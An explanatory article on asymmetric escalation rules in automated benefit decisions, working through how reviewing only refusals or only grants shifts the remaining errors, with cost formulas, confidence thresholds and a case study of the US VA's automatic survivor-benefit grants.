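# Asymmetric escalation rules and the errors that pass without human review

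## What an asymmetric escalation rule is

An asymmetric escalation rule makes an automated decision system escalate decisions in one direction, such as refusals, and lets decisions in the other direction take effect without review. Escalating means passing a case or proposed decision to a person before the decision takes effect. Benefits agencies, health insurers and immigration departments use such rules, often to ensure that a person reviews every refusal. They need these rules even more when they use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and can take actions such as deciding a claim and sending the letter. Whichever direction the rule escalates, some wrong decisions reach a reviewer and others do not, so the choice affects how many errors remain, who bears them and whether anyone finds out.

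### One claim, from application to appeal

Suppose a warehouse worker loses a job and claims unemployment benefit from a US state agency that uses an AI agent. According to *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024), state adjudicators mainly consider whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and whether they left the job through no fault of their own. The agent reads the application, the pay records and a form from the employer, applies the state's rules and proposes a decision.

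This agency escalates only refusals. If the agent finds the worker eligible, it authorises the payment and sends the letter, and no employee opens the file. If the agent interprets a code on the employer's form as a resignation, it proposes a refusal, and the case goes to an adjudicator. She can ring the employer, learn that the warehouse closed a whole shift, and grant the claim, or she can agree with the agent, and the refusal takes effect.

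The worker is invented, but the procedure is close to one in use. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes a system at the US Department of Veterans Affairs that extracts data from scanned documents, applies fixed rules, authorises payment and writes the letter. The system passes any claim it cannot grant to staff.

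The letter matters because it may be all the claimant learns about the decision. For veterans' benefits, federal law requires it to summarise the evidence, list findings in the claimant's favour and, after a refusal, name the elements that the claim did not satisfy. A worker who receives a refusal with that detail can compare it with what happened at the warehouse, and appeal. If the agent mistakenly pays a worker who did resign, that worker also gets a letter, but has no reason to appeal and may not know that anything is wrong. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, and the reversal rate is the share of decided appeals that change the decision.

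### Four outcomes and two errors

A grant gives the claimant what they asked for. An adverse decision refuses, cuts or stops a benefit, or imposes a debt or penalty. In the table, "denied" covers all of these.

| | Granted | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled | Correct grant | Wrongful denial |
| Not entitled | Wrongful grant | Correct denial |

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) call the same four outcomes true and false positives and negatives, where "positive" means good for the person concerned. Other writers use "positive" for a finding that some condition holds. For them, a false positive in fraud detection is an innocent person accused of fraud, which is a false negative in Cofone and Strandburg's terms. The terms "wrongful grant" and "wrongful denial" avoid this confusion.

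An escalation rule can sort cases only by the columns of this table, because the agent knows what it proposes to do but cannot be sure whether the claimant is entitled. A rule that escalates refusals therefore sends both correct and wrongful denials to a reviewer, and lets both correct and wrongful grants through without review. The reviewed side is the direction that people check before it takes effect, and the unreviewed side is the other direction.

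A strict version of the rule changes which errors the machine can make. Anterior, a company that automates prior authorization (an insurer's decision, before treatment, on whether to cover it), built a system that recommends approval or escalation, never denial. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) therefore counts correct approvals, false approvals, correct escalations and unnecessary escalations, but has no category for wrongful denials. When the system errs against a patient, the result is an unnecessary escalation, which takes time, and any denial that follows is a person's decision. The company could count false approvals only because nurses reviewed all 7,166 cases in the study, including the approvals.

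Review does not guarantee correction either. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions sent to a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates reviews in SNAP, the US food assistance programme once known as food stamps. The simulation gives a reviewer an 80% chance of correcting a real error that an AI tool has flagged, and a 50% chance when the reviewer has to search part of a case without a flag. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, but they illustrate that some errors remain after review.

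Errors also differ in whether they repeat. A random error comes from something that affects only one case, such as a smudged scan or a caseworker typing 2,100 for 1,200. A systematic error comes from a defect in a rule, model or data source, and it recurs in every case of the same kind until someone fixes the defect. For example, an agent that mistakes fortnightly pay for weekly pay will double the recorded income of every claimant who is paid fortnightly.

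Cofone and Strandburg expect random errors to fall evenly on both sides, and treat a lopsided pattern as a sign that somebody chose it or never thought about it. That is reasonable for error rates but not for raw counts. If 800 of 1,000 claims come from entitled people and a system gets 5% of each group wrong at random, it wrongly denies 40 claims and wrongly grants 10, even though it isn't biased toward denying or granting.

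### Four ways of routing cases to people

The warehouse worker's agency sends only refusals to a person for review. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, does much the same in WISeR, a pilot in six states where private technology companies decide coverage requests. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to confirm that a request fails the coverage criteria before the company refuses it on those grounds. It sets no matching step before an approval.

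Other agencies check only grants. SNAP comes close to this with preauthorization review, in which experienced staff double-check a case after the caseworker decides and before benefits go out.

A risk score can also determine which cases go to human review. Many US states already use predictive models to choose which SNAP cases to review, according to Chohlas-Wood, and the Dutch childcare benefit is a better-known example. Which errors reviewers see depends on what the score predicts, even if it looks neutral between grants and refusals. The model in Chohlas-Wood's simulation predicts which payments are more than $56 too high or too low. A model trained only on past overpayments would send reviewers almost nothing but suspected wrongful grants.

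Some systems instead have a person review a decision only if the claimant objects. A California privacy rule, in the copy published by myctrl.tools, provides for a human reviewer who considers the person's appeal and has authority to change the decision. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, debts stood unless the claimant objected. Strictly speaking, this is not escalation, since the decision can take effect before anyone reviews it. The review is still asymmetric, because claimants rarely object to decisions that pay them.

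Real systems don't always fit these categories neatly, and how they are classified depends largely on what an agency counts as a refusal. A WISeR company may dismiss a request that has missing or invalid information, and nobody then reviews it for medical necessity. The provider can usually submit a new request, but until then the patient is no better off than after a refusal. Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2022), lets software find a routine visitor-visa applicant eligible but not refuse one. An officer still decides whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision on every application, so the asymmetry applies only to the eligibility step.

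### Why institutions review one direction

The case for reviewing refusals starts with the harm a wrongful denial can do. It can leave a household without money for rent or food during an appeal, while a wrongful grant of the same amount is a small loss spread over all taxpayers. Cofone and Strandburg make this argument about food stamps, where they think refusing a family in need is "almost certainly" worse for society than feeding one that is not. They compare it with the principle in criminal law, at least in its rhetoric, that it is better to free ten guilty people than to punish one innocent person. They do not measure the difference, though for subsistence benefits the claim hardly needs measurement. This argument supports tolerating more wrongful grants than wrongful denials, but it does not follow that nobody should review the grants. A wrongful grant can also hurt the recipient if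 the agency asks for the money back after the household has spent it.

Public money pulls the other way. One wrongful grant is cheap, but a programme makes a great many payments. The national SNAP payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, as Blake (2026), in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, reports. From October 2027, most states with a rate of 6% or more must pay between 5% and 15% of their benefit costs, which the federal government used to cover in full. Chohlas-Wood puts the possible bill for some states at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars a year, and notes that some have considered leaving the programme. An official facing that bill has every reason to check payments before they go out, and recipients have some interest in the check as well, if the alternative is no programme. (The error rate adds underpayments to overpayments, so it is not a measure of money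 lost.)

Institutions also have self-interested motives. Cofone and Strandburg note, for example, that wrongful grants may be more visible to a decision-maker's superiors than wrongful denials, or that the decision-maker may bear the cost of a grant while someone else benefits. An office may also lean towards granting to avoid complaints. A review rule can counter such motives. Hanson (2026) describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* how Medicare pays the WISeR companies a share of the savings when a request does not end in a paid claim. The companies therefore gain from refusals, and requiring a clinician to review every denial puts a check on the decisions they have a financial reason to make.

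The law mostly protects people against adverse decisions. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about stopping disability benefits, the US Supreme Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of a wrongful deprivation and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. Martin and colleagues conclude from it that procedure should fit the risk, for AI as for human officials. The test concerns deprivation, and a wrongful grant deprives no particular person of anything, so nobody is ready to challenge it in court.

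Federal policy on AI follows a similar pattern. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, directs agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. According to the National Law Review, these include human oversight and remedies or appeals for the people affected. The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, pointed out that the updated guidance had dropped express notice of adverse actions by AI systems, and without notice a right of appeal is hard to use. Congress has sometimes focused on approvals rather than refusals, however. One of its principles for automating veterans' claims, in the PACT Act of 2022, was that staff should continue making the decisions to approve claims and grant benefits.

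Finally, reviewers are scarce. Chohlas-Wood's simulation allows ten minutes for checking one part of a case, such as earned income. At that pace, 100,000 cases take nearly 16,700 hours, or nine to ten people working full time for a year, and a full review covers several parts. If the agency refuses one claim in five and checks only refusals, two people can do the work. Cuts are making reviewers scarcer while AI helps people file more claims. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) attributes that view to an IT official at the US Agriculture Department, which oversees SNAP. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites German social courts whose caseload rose 55% in 2025, which the courts largely attribute to AI-generated claims.

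Delays also harm people. Before the pandemic, US states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time, but Martin and colleagues note that the figure fell below 60% when applications surged. An agency that made every correct grant wait for a reviewer would risk similar delays. Limited staff time explains why an agency reviews only some decisions, but not which ones, since it could save just as much time by checking a random fifth of all decisions.

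### When one system decides every case

Nearly half of SNAP denials in 2022 either rested on an incorrect human decision or lacked proper notice, according to Martin and colleagues, but caseworkers do not all make the same mistake. Suppose 200 caseworkers decide 500 claims each, and 2% of claims involve an unusual kind of income. A caseworker who misunderstands the rule for that income gets about 10 claims wrong, and colleagues who understand it may notice. If a single system with the same misunderstanding decides all 100,000 claims, it gets 2,000 wrong, all in the same direction. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system that falsely accused thousands of claimants of fraud.

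The VA Office of Inspector General points out that under fixed rules, a defect in any step recurs until someone fixes it. An AI agent built on a language model is less predictable and may handle two similar claims differently. But the same model reads every file with the same instructions, so a misreading caused by the model or the instructions will also tend to repeat. One clear advantage of this uniformity is that a single repair corrects all later cases, whereas retraining 200 people takes months and works for only some of them.

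Someone must first notice the defect, and the direction of review greatly affects whether that happens. Under a rule that escalates only refusals, a defect that produces wrongful denials sends reviewers 2,000 cases with the same mistaken reason, and an attentive reviewer may spot it within days. If the defect produces wrongful grants, the agency makes 2,000 payments that no reviewer sees. A random audit can reach them because it fully checks decisions drawn by chance, including decisions that no rule would have escalated. Martin and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that agencies regularly set aside a random sample of an AI system's outputs and check whether they are right.

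## How reviewing one direction moves the remaining errors

Eight quantities determine the number and direction of the wrong decisions that remain under an escalation rule. One of them, the wrongful reversal rate, is the share of correct decisions that a reviewer changes by mistake.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | N | 100,000 |
| Share of claimants who are entitled | p | 70% |
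| Share of entitled claimants the agent wrongly denies | a | 5% |
| Share of other claimants the agent wrongly pays | b | 10% |
| Share of denials that people review | d | none or all |
| Share of grants that people review | g | none or all |
| Catch rate | c | 80% |
| Wrongful reversal rate | e | 2% |

The values are invented.

Without human review, the agent wrongly denies 3,500 of the 70,000 entitled claimants and correctly pays the other 66,500. It wrongly pays 3,000 of the 30,000 who are not entitled and correctly denies the other 27,000. It therefore issues 30,500 denials and 69,500 grants. It makes 6,500 errors, and 46% of them are wrongful grants.

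Now the agency has people review every denial. They catch 80% of the 3,500 wrongful denials, which leaves 700. But they also wrongly reverse 2% of the 27,000 correct denials, which adds 540 wrongful grants to the 3,000 that nobody reviewed. Total errors fall to 4,240, of which 3,540 (83%) are wrongful grants.

If the agency instead reviews every grant, reviewers catch 2,400 of the 3,000 wrongful grants and leave 600. They also wrongly reverse 2% of the 66,500 correct grants, so 1,330 entitled people lose a payment the agent had approved. Adding the 3,500 wrongful denials that no reviewer saw gives 4,830 wrongful denials, or 89% of the 5,430 remaining errors.

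| People review | Reviews | Wrongful denials | Wrongful grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| Every denial | 30,500 | 700 | 3,540 | 4,240 |
| Every grant | 69,500 | 4,830 | 600 | 5,430 |
| Everything | 100,000 | 2,030 | 1,140 | 3,170 |

For any other values, including partial review of cases picked at random, the two totals are:

wrongful denials = N·p·[a·(1 − d·c) + (1 − a)·g·e]

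wrongful grants = N·(1 − p)·[b·(1 − g·c) + (1 − b)·d·e]

### Why the total falls while the remainder concentrates

In the second formula, d appears only with a plus sign, so reviewing more denials adds a few wrongful grants and never removes any. Total errors still fall in the example because reviewers remove 2,800 wrongful denials and create only 540 wrongful grants. The remaining errors shift toward wrongful grants because review removes only wrongful denials.

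Better reviewers make the remaining errors more lopsided, so a lopsided result is not a sign of careless review. If reviewers caught every wrongful denial and never reversed a correct one, the 3,000 remaining errors would all be wrongful grants.

The same shift changes how reliable each kind of letter is. Before review, 11.5% of the agent's denials and 4.3% of its grants are wrong. After people review every denial, 2.6% of the final denials and 4.9% of the final grants are wrong. A manager who checks quality by reading denial letters would find a large improvement. The reviewers' log would list 3,340 reversals, all from denial to grant, and none of the agent's 3,000 wrongful grants.

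Something similar happens outside benefits. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write lists of acceptable answers for marking other systems' work. When the researchers planted mistakes in these lists, reviewing models found wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can challenge an answer on the list but has to think of a missing one unprompted. Review that mainly removes wrong answers therefore leaves mostly omissions. In a production system with 43,227 scored items, omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions in the answer keys by ten to one. This ratio is observational, and the cause differs from the benefits case, where the reviewer never receives the file.

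### When a review pays

Reviews cost money and the two types of error may differ in harm, so reducing the number of errors does not by itself justify a review. For one class of decisions, such as all denials, we can ask what one more review is worth.

Let q be the share of decisions in the class that are wrong. With probability q the reviewer has a wrong decision in front of her. She corrects it with probability c and so avoids its cost, L. With probability 1 − q the decision is right. She reverses it anyway with probability e, and that causes the opposite error, which costs M. The review itself costs k. It pays when

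q·c·L − (1 − q)·e·M > k

For denials, L is the cost of a wrongful denial and M the cost of a wrongful grant. For grants the two swap places.

In the example, q is 11.5% for denials and 4.3% for grants. Suppose a review costs $20 and either error costs $1,000. Reviewing a denial then gains about $74, well above the cost of the review, while reviewing a grant gains about $15, which is less than the review costs. An asymmetric rule makes sense here even though the two errors are equally harmful, because wrong decisions are more common among the denials.

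If a wrongful denial costs $3,000 and a wrongful grant still costs $1,000, the case for the rule becomes much stronger. Reviewing a denial gains $258, while reviewing a grant loses $23 even before the agency pays the reviewer, because her occasional wrongful reversals now do more damage than her corrections prevent. With these error rates, reviewing every grant is harmful even if the review is free once a wrongful denial costs more than about 1.8 times as much as a wrongful grant.

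Larger sums can remove the justification for reviewing only denials. If both errors cost $5,000, reviewing a grant gains $77 and reviewing a denial gains $370. Both gains exceed the $20 cost of a review, so the agency should review both if it can. A staff shortage may still force it to review only denials, but then the grants go unreviewed because of the shortage, and the agency shouldn't describe them as safe to leave alone.

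The mix of applicants can also cause the rule to send the wrong decisions to review. Suppose the agent and reviewers are the same, but only 30% of claimants are entitled, as might happen in a programme with strict conditions that few applicants understand. The agent makes 1,500 wrongful denials among 64,500 denials, and 7,000 wrongful grants among 35,500 grants. Reviewers who check every denial catch 1,200 errors but create 1,260, so the total rises, whereas reviewers who check every grant catch 5,600 and create 570.

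In that programme, the greater harm of a wrongful denial does not justify reviewing only refusals. If a wrongful denial costs $3,000 and a wrongful grant costs $1,000, reviewing a denial gains $36 and reviewing a grant gains $110. The usual argument for reviewing refusals is based on the harm of a wrongful denial, L. The test also requires q, which an agency cannot know for a type of decision it never reviews.

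Wrongful reversals matter more when the agent is more accurate. If both errors are equally harmful and reviews are free, review reduces harm only when q exceeds e ÷ (c + e), or 2.4% in the example. In the programme where 70% are entitled, a new agent that made a tenth as many errors in each direction would make 650 errors unaided. If people then reviewed every denial and still wrongly reversed 2% of the correct ones, 964 errors would remain. Reviewers might become more reluctant to overrule a more accurate agent, but that would probably lower the catch rate too.

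*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) reaches a similar condition with fewer terms. It studies systems that read fields from financial documents, where a misread amount may cost far more than a misread reference. It uses a single residual error rate that covers both the errors a reviewer misses and those she introduces. Review pays if it lowers the chance of error by more than k ÷ L. For the example's denials, review lowers that chance from 11.5% to 4.1%, and this 7.4-point drop gives the $74 gain on a $1,000 error. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits fields with different consequences. But its formula gives each field only one loss, so it does not separate a wrongful denial that the reviewer missed from a wrongful grant that she created.

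The values of k and c can also change within an office. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts the delay each review causes for everyone behind it in the queue, so an agency that includes only the reviewer's wages in k will review too much when its backlog is long. In the same model, the chance that an error survives falls exponentially with review time, so each extra minute catches fewer errors than the last. If a half-hour review catches 80% of errors, a 15-minute review catches 55%. A busy agency may do better with shorter reviews of more cases, although error detection in real files does not always follow this curve.

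Within a class of cases that look alike, the test recommends reviewing all or none, because if one review is worthwhile, so is the next. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) examined whether an AI reviewer follows this pattern by giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 AI-written drafts to check against company accounts. Each lookup counted as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile once the stated error rate exceeded 4.5%. In almost every review, the model checked either every line or none, and it switched from none to all near that rate. At 5%, where the expected time lost was nearly the same either way, it checked everything in 54% of reviews. The model could do this because its instructions stated the true error rate, a figure an agency lacks for the side it leaves unreviewed.

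That gap matters if somebody asks the agency to defend its rule. Cofone and Strandburg propose that a lopsided pattern of errors should create a rebuttable presumption in favour of more disclosure, so that the decision-maker must either explain the pattern or reveal more about the system. They accept two explanations, that one error costs society more or that one is more expensive to avoid, and both correspond to terms in the test. An agency that reviews only denials and ends up with 83% wrongful grants could rebut the presumption by producing its values for q, c, e and the costs, but it could not do so if it had merely assumed that refusals are the more dangerous decisions.

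### Defects that grow until someone finds them

The calculation so far treats errors as a steady share of decisions. That fits random errors reasonably well. Next year brings another 3,000 wrongful grants, scattered among unrelated files, and finding one says little about where the others are. For a systematic error, the total depends on how long discovery and repair take:

errors from a defect = decisions per week × share affected × weeks until repair

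Suppose the 100,000 claims arrive over a year and a new defect gets 2% of them wrong, about 38 a week. If it produces wrongful denials, and the people who review every denial spot the pattern after two weeks, they will have seen about 77 errors and corrected 62, leaving about 15. If it produces wrongful grants and nobody finds it for eighteen months, 3,000 wrongful grants will accumulate. Doubling either the number of claims or the delay doubles that total.

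The test measures a review's value only by whether it corrects the decision under review, but a review that exposes a defect also prevents every later error of the same kind. Counting only the corrections, each review of a grant in the $1,000 example loses about $5, so reviewing all 69,500 would waste money. Checking 1,000 grants at random would lose less than $5,000 a year, and if that check found the defect a year earlier, it would prevent 2,000 wrongful grants worth $2 million. The best number of decisions to check depends on how rare a defect the agency wants to find, but it is seldom zero, even for a side that fails the test.

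Defects can also survive on the reviewed side, because an average catch rate hides large differences between kinds of error. If reviewers look up wages in the same database as the agent, they might catch every typing mistake but no mistakes in the database. Their overall catch rate could still be 80%, while the wrongful denials caused by database mistakes accumulate as though nobody were reviewing them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lists such correlated errors among the complications that its formula ignores.

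Chohlas-Wood tested how much a better detector helps. In the SNAP simulation, an AI tool flags 80% of the errors it can detect, but there are some types it cannot detect at all. When reviewers examined only flagged cases and the tool's detection rate rose to 100%, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. When reviewers also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review, 25 met it, even with a detection rate of 60%. Ordinary review could find the types of error that the tool missed even when its detection rate was perfect. These simulated results depend on how many errors the model assumes the tool cannot detect. The same reasoning applies to asymmetric rules, because better review of one class of cases does not catch errors outside that class.

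### Escalating by confidence

An agent can also decline to decide the cases it is unsure about and pass them to a person. In computer science, a classifier that can do this has a "reject option". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work that Chow and Hellman published in 1970.

Chow's rule needs three costs, for a correct decision, a wrong decision and a rejected case. Call them w_c, w_e and w_r. If the chance of error is q, letting the machine decide costs (1 − q)·w_c + q·w_e on average, and passing the case on costs w_r. The machine should pass it on when

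q > (w_r − w_c) ÷ (w_e − w_c)

If a correct decision costs nothing, an error costs $1,000 and a person's time costs $50 per case, the machine should send any case with more than a 5% chance of error to a person. That threshold is the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the same ratio for situations where all types of error cost the same.

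Using one escalation threshold for both grants and denials can lose money when one error costs more than the other. Suppose human review costs $50, a wrongful grant costs $1,000 and a wrongful denial costs $3,000. The agent should then escalate a grant when its chance of being wrong exceeds 5%, and a denial when it exceeds 1.7%. With a common threshold of 5%, the agent would issue a denial that had a 4% chance of being wrong, at an expected loss of $120, instead of sending it to a person for $50. The simple rule also treats everything after the handover as one fixed cost, so it does not account for whether the reviewer tends to miss wrongful denials or create wrongful grants.

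Researchers have long known how to use separate thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed one for each class, for a different reason: Chow's rule stops being optimal when the machine's estimates of its chances of error are wrong. The 2018 paper instead limits the share of cases the machine may reject in each class, which helps when nobody can state the costs. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that even with a perfect reviewer, the right threshold depends on which decision the machine proposes.

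A refusals-only rule is an extreme pair of confidence thresholds. The agent sends every refusal to human review and no grants, regardless of its confidence. This is rarely the most efficient arrangement, because a few grants on which the agent is close to guessing will usually deserve review more than the clearest refusals do. But the rule has a practical advantage over other thresholds because it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence being accurate.

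*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) defines risk as impact × (1 − confidence), with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal with an impact of 0.9 and 95% confidence scores 0.045, while a grant with an impact of 0.3 and 90% confidence scores 0.03. The refusal therefore goes to a person first, even though the agent is more confident in it. The score is q·L, the expected loss from leaving the decision unreviewed. It doesn't account for how much a review would help, and Sarker presents it as a conceptual proposal that has not been field-tested.

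All such rules fail when an agent is confidently wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues describe two grounds for rejection: ambiguity, where the model cannot determine the right answer from the information it has, and novelty, where the case is unlike anything in its training data. An agent that mistakes fortnightly pay for weekly pay may show no sign of either, because the claim looks ordinary and nothing flags the calculation as doubtful.

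The most developed recent version for AI agents comes from the company Scale AI. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, ask how much human review an agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. The agent finishes each case and states its confidence. Above a threshold its answer stands, and below it a person takes the case. Then

reliability = (share accepted × success rate of accepted cases) + (share escalated × success rate after review)

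The researchers applied this to 16 agent systems and 750 medical-record audits, with questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. They assumed that review succeeds 90% of the time. Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better.

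If review succeeds 90% of the time and accepted cases succeed less often, no threshold can raise overall reliability above 90%. When the researchers lowered the assumed success rate of review to 80%, the average share of cases needing review across all systems and targets rose from 53% to 76%. They also calculated the lowest review success rate at which each system would still qualify, which an agency can compare with its own staff's rate. Escalated cases tend to be harder than average, so a rate measured on ordinary files may overstate how well staff handle them.

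The formula adds both kinds of error together, so it does not show the difference an asymmetric rule makes. In the 100,000-claim example, reviewing all 69,500 grants gives a reliability of 94.6%, and so does reviewing a random 47% of denials, which takes only about 14,400 reviews. But the first policy leaves 4,830 wrongful denials, while the second leaves about 2,170. The READY framework allows an optional separate limit on losses where some failures are worse than others, but the medical study did not use it to choose thresholds.

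That study also applied one threshold to every verdict, and its results give some reason to doubt the choice. Across the 16 systems, 86% of "yes" verdicts were right but only 66% of "no" verdicts, although the average stated confidence was 89% for both. Chatrath and colleagues defend the common threshold on the ground that confidence still helps to rank cases within each verdict. It does, but a "no" was more than twice as likely as a "yes" to be wrong, and the agents' average confidence gave almost no hint of it. A threshold that ignores the verdict throws that information away. ("Yes" and "no" here are answers to clinical questions, so the figures do not suggest that agents are generally worse at refusing claims.)

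The researchers also tested a rule that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person and applied the confidence threshold to the rest. They expected it to waste reviewers' time, but it required people to review 48.9% of cases on average, compared with 53.0% for the confidence threshold alone. They acknowledge that using both the verdict and the confidence would work better than using either alone. They still object that such a rule depends on one kind of verdict being unreliable in this particular set of cases, and that the rule would not detect a change. A rule that escalates only refusals has the same weakness. It may suit an agent that errs mostly towards refusing, but it would keep sending refusals to staff even after an update had made the agent err towards granting.

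## Automatic approvals with only refusals sent to staff

In May 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began phasing in a rule under which software approves some survivors' claims automatically and sends only refusals to staff. The claims are for Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a monthly payment to the spouse, children or parents of a veteran whose death resulted from military service. The software follows fixed rules and is simpler than an AI agent, but it takes a claim through the same steps, from reading the documents to sending the letter. The VA's inspector general has since examined a sample of the approvals that no employee saw.

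### How the system handles a survivor's claim

The system's rules check whether the claimant is an eligible survivor and whether a condition connected with military service caused the death. The system automatically grants a claim that passes every rule. If a claim fails a rule at any stage, the system transfers it to staff at a centre in Philadelphia.

When the rules cannot grant a claim, it goes to staff without a proposed refusal, and they process it by hand. One employee gathers the evidence, another decides, and the person who enters the decision may not also authorise it. A claim that the rules can grant may be approved without any staff involvement.

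### What inspectors found in the automatic grants

The VA Office of Inspector General reviewed two random samples of 80 grants, drawn from the roughly 8,100 made from September 2023 through August 2024. One sample was limited to deaths that high blood pressure had caused or contributed to, because early testing had suggested more mistakes in those cases. The other covered all other causes of death.

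The available evidence supported most of the grants, but nine of the 160 had an error that affected payment. The inspectors' central estimates for all the grants were about 420 such errors, or 5%, and $6.7 million in improper payments. Because they found only nine cases, the 90% confidence interval for the number of errors was wide, from about 120 to 710. They therefore reported cautious minimums of 2% of grants and $2.7 million in improper payments.

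In the earlier example, if both errors did equal harm, even free reviews were worthwhile only when more than 2.4% of decisions were wrong. The inspectors' minimum of 2% is just below that threshold and their central estimate of 5% is well above it, so the sample isn't enough to decide whether VA should have people check every grant.

The payment errors also included both overpayments and underpayments. The system granted benefits for deaths unrelated to military service and to claimants whose eligibility it had not verified, but it also set wrong start dates and missed extra payments for surviving spouses who needed a caregiver. If only refusals go to staff, underpayments like these are not reviewed, because the claims were approved.

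Nearly all of the decisions or letters had at least one legal or procedural defect, though some defects matter much more than others. None of the 160 sampled decisions listed the evidence properly, and most mentioned only the death certificate. In 145 cases the letter left out the required findings in the claimant's favour, such as that she was an eligible dependant. Those findings bind officials who look at the claim later. More trivially, about 6,500 decisions came with an internal summary sheet whose items were in the wrong order. VA maintains that its automated decisions meet every legal requirement, although its own staff agreed in 2025 with the criticisms about evidence and favourable findings.

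An analyst had reported the evidence problem in April 2020. The Pension and Fiduciary Service, the part of VA that runs the programme, decided that the law was satisfied because the letter would mention the application and the decision would mention the death certificate. It closed the report the same month. The inspectors' sample began more than three years later, and every decision in it had the same defect.

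The service's quality checks were unlikely to reopen the question. For claims that staff decide, its checklist covers whether the evidence summary is complete and whether staff researched the claim properly. For automated claims, it mainly covered whether the system had misread data, departed from its requirements or reached the wrong result. VA argues that manual checklists are meant to catch variation between people, which fixed rules do not have. That is a fair reason to check different things, but if the rules omit something the law requires, every letter will omit it, and a check of whether the system followed its rules will not catch the omission.

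VA had already struggled to check its own automation. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined software that summarised blood pressure readings for staff deciding disability claims. VA's internal reviewers had reported 100% accuracy for summaries that OIG found deficient. A contractor later found deficiencies in every summary it examined.

The inspectors looked at 20 more automatic grants from September and October 2025 and found similar errors, which they confirmed in November. In July 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation on the checklist but still listed the one on legal compliance as open. VA had planned to finish that work by the end of October 2026, after moving to a new platform.

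The inspectors sampled only grants, so they could not measure how many entitled survivors VA turned away after a transfer to staff, or how long those survivors waited. They also could not determine whether the system leans towards granting, because a sample of grants contains no wrongful denials. They had no comparison group of grants made by staff, so a 5% rate of payment errors might be better or worse than the staff rate. At least one defect also occurred in staff decisions. VA's manual required a long explanation of each decision, but officials told the inspectors that staff often wrote short ones too.

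### Congress had asked for people to approve claims

The PACT Act of 2022 required VA to send Congress a plan for modernising its benefits technology and to describe how the plan would follow certain principles. Under these principles, staff would still make the decisions to grant benefits, and automation "should not be end-to-end". It should make decisions faster and more accurate without weakening due process or VA's duty to notify claimants. These principles are almost the reverse of VA's rule, which allows the system to grant a claim without staff but requires staff to decide any refusal.

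VA sent its plan in March 2023 and a supplement in December 2024. According to the inspectors, neither document disclosed that the system granted some death benefits with no human involvement.

In reply, VA cited an opinion its lawyers gave a week before the act became law. They read the principles as aspirations, because the text uses "should" rather than "must", and concluded that the act would not stop VA from paying certain survivor benefits automatically. VA added that it had automated another category of death benefit since 2014, using a process that Congress later wrote into law. A similar bill that the House passed in 2022, US Congress' *Department of Veterans Affairs Principles of Benefits Automation Act*, lends some support to the lawyers' reading. It expressed its principles as a "sense of Congress", which states an opinion without binding anyone.

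The reply reasonably defends the automatic grants but does not address the complaint about the plan. Even under the lawyers' reading, VA had to describe how it intended to incorporate the principles, and Congress could hardly judge that without knowing that end-to-end grants existed. VA consulted its lawyers again, and the inspector general closed this recommendation in July 2026.

### When the system refuses without telling staff

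A rule that sends only refusals to staff protects claimants only if the system recognises every refusal. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025) examined a burial claims system that did not recognise them all.

A family can claim a burial allowance, a plot allowance and the cost of transporting the body in a single burial claim. The system could decide the two allowances but could not read an itemised funeral bill, so VA's policy was for it to transfer any request for transport costs to staff.

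A law that Congress had passed two years earlier took effect on 5 January 2023 and extended transport payments to many more families. Neither the Pension and Fiduciary Service nor VA's lawyers realised how broadly it applied until March 2023. The system had no rule for transferring the newly eligible claims to staff, so it refused the transport costs without human review. One surviving spouse applied in June 2023 and enclosed an itemised receipt. The system paid the burial and plot allowances but refused the transport costs, and staff paid the missing $655 in September.

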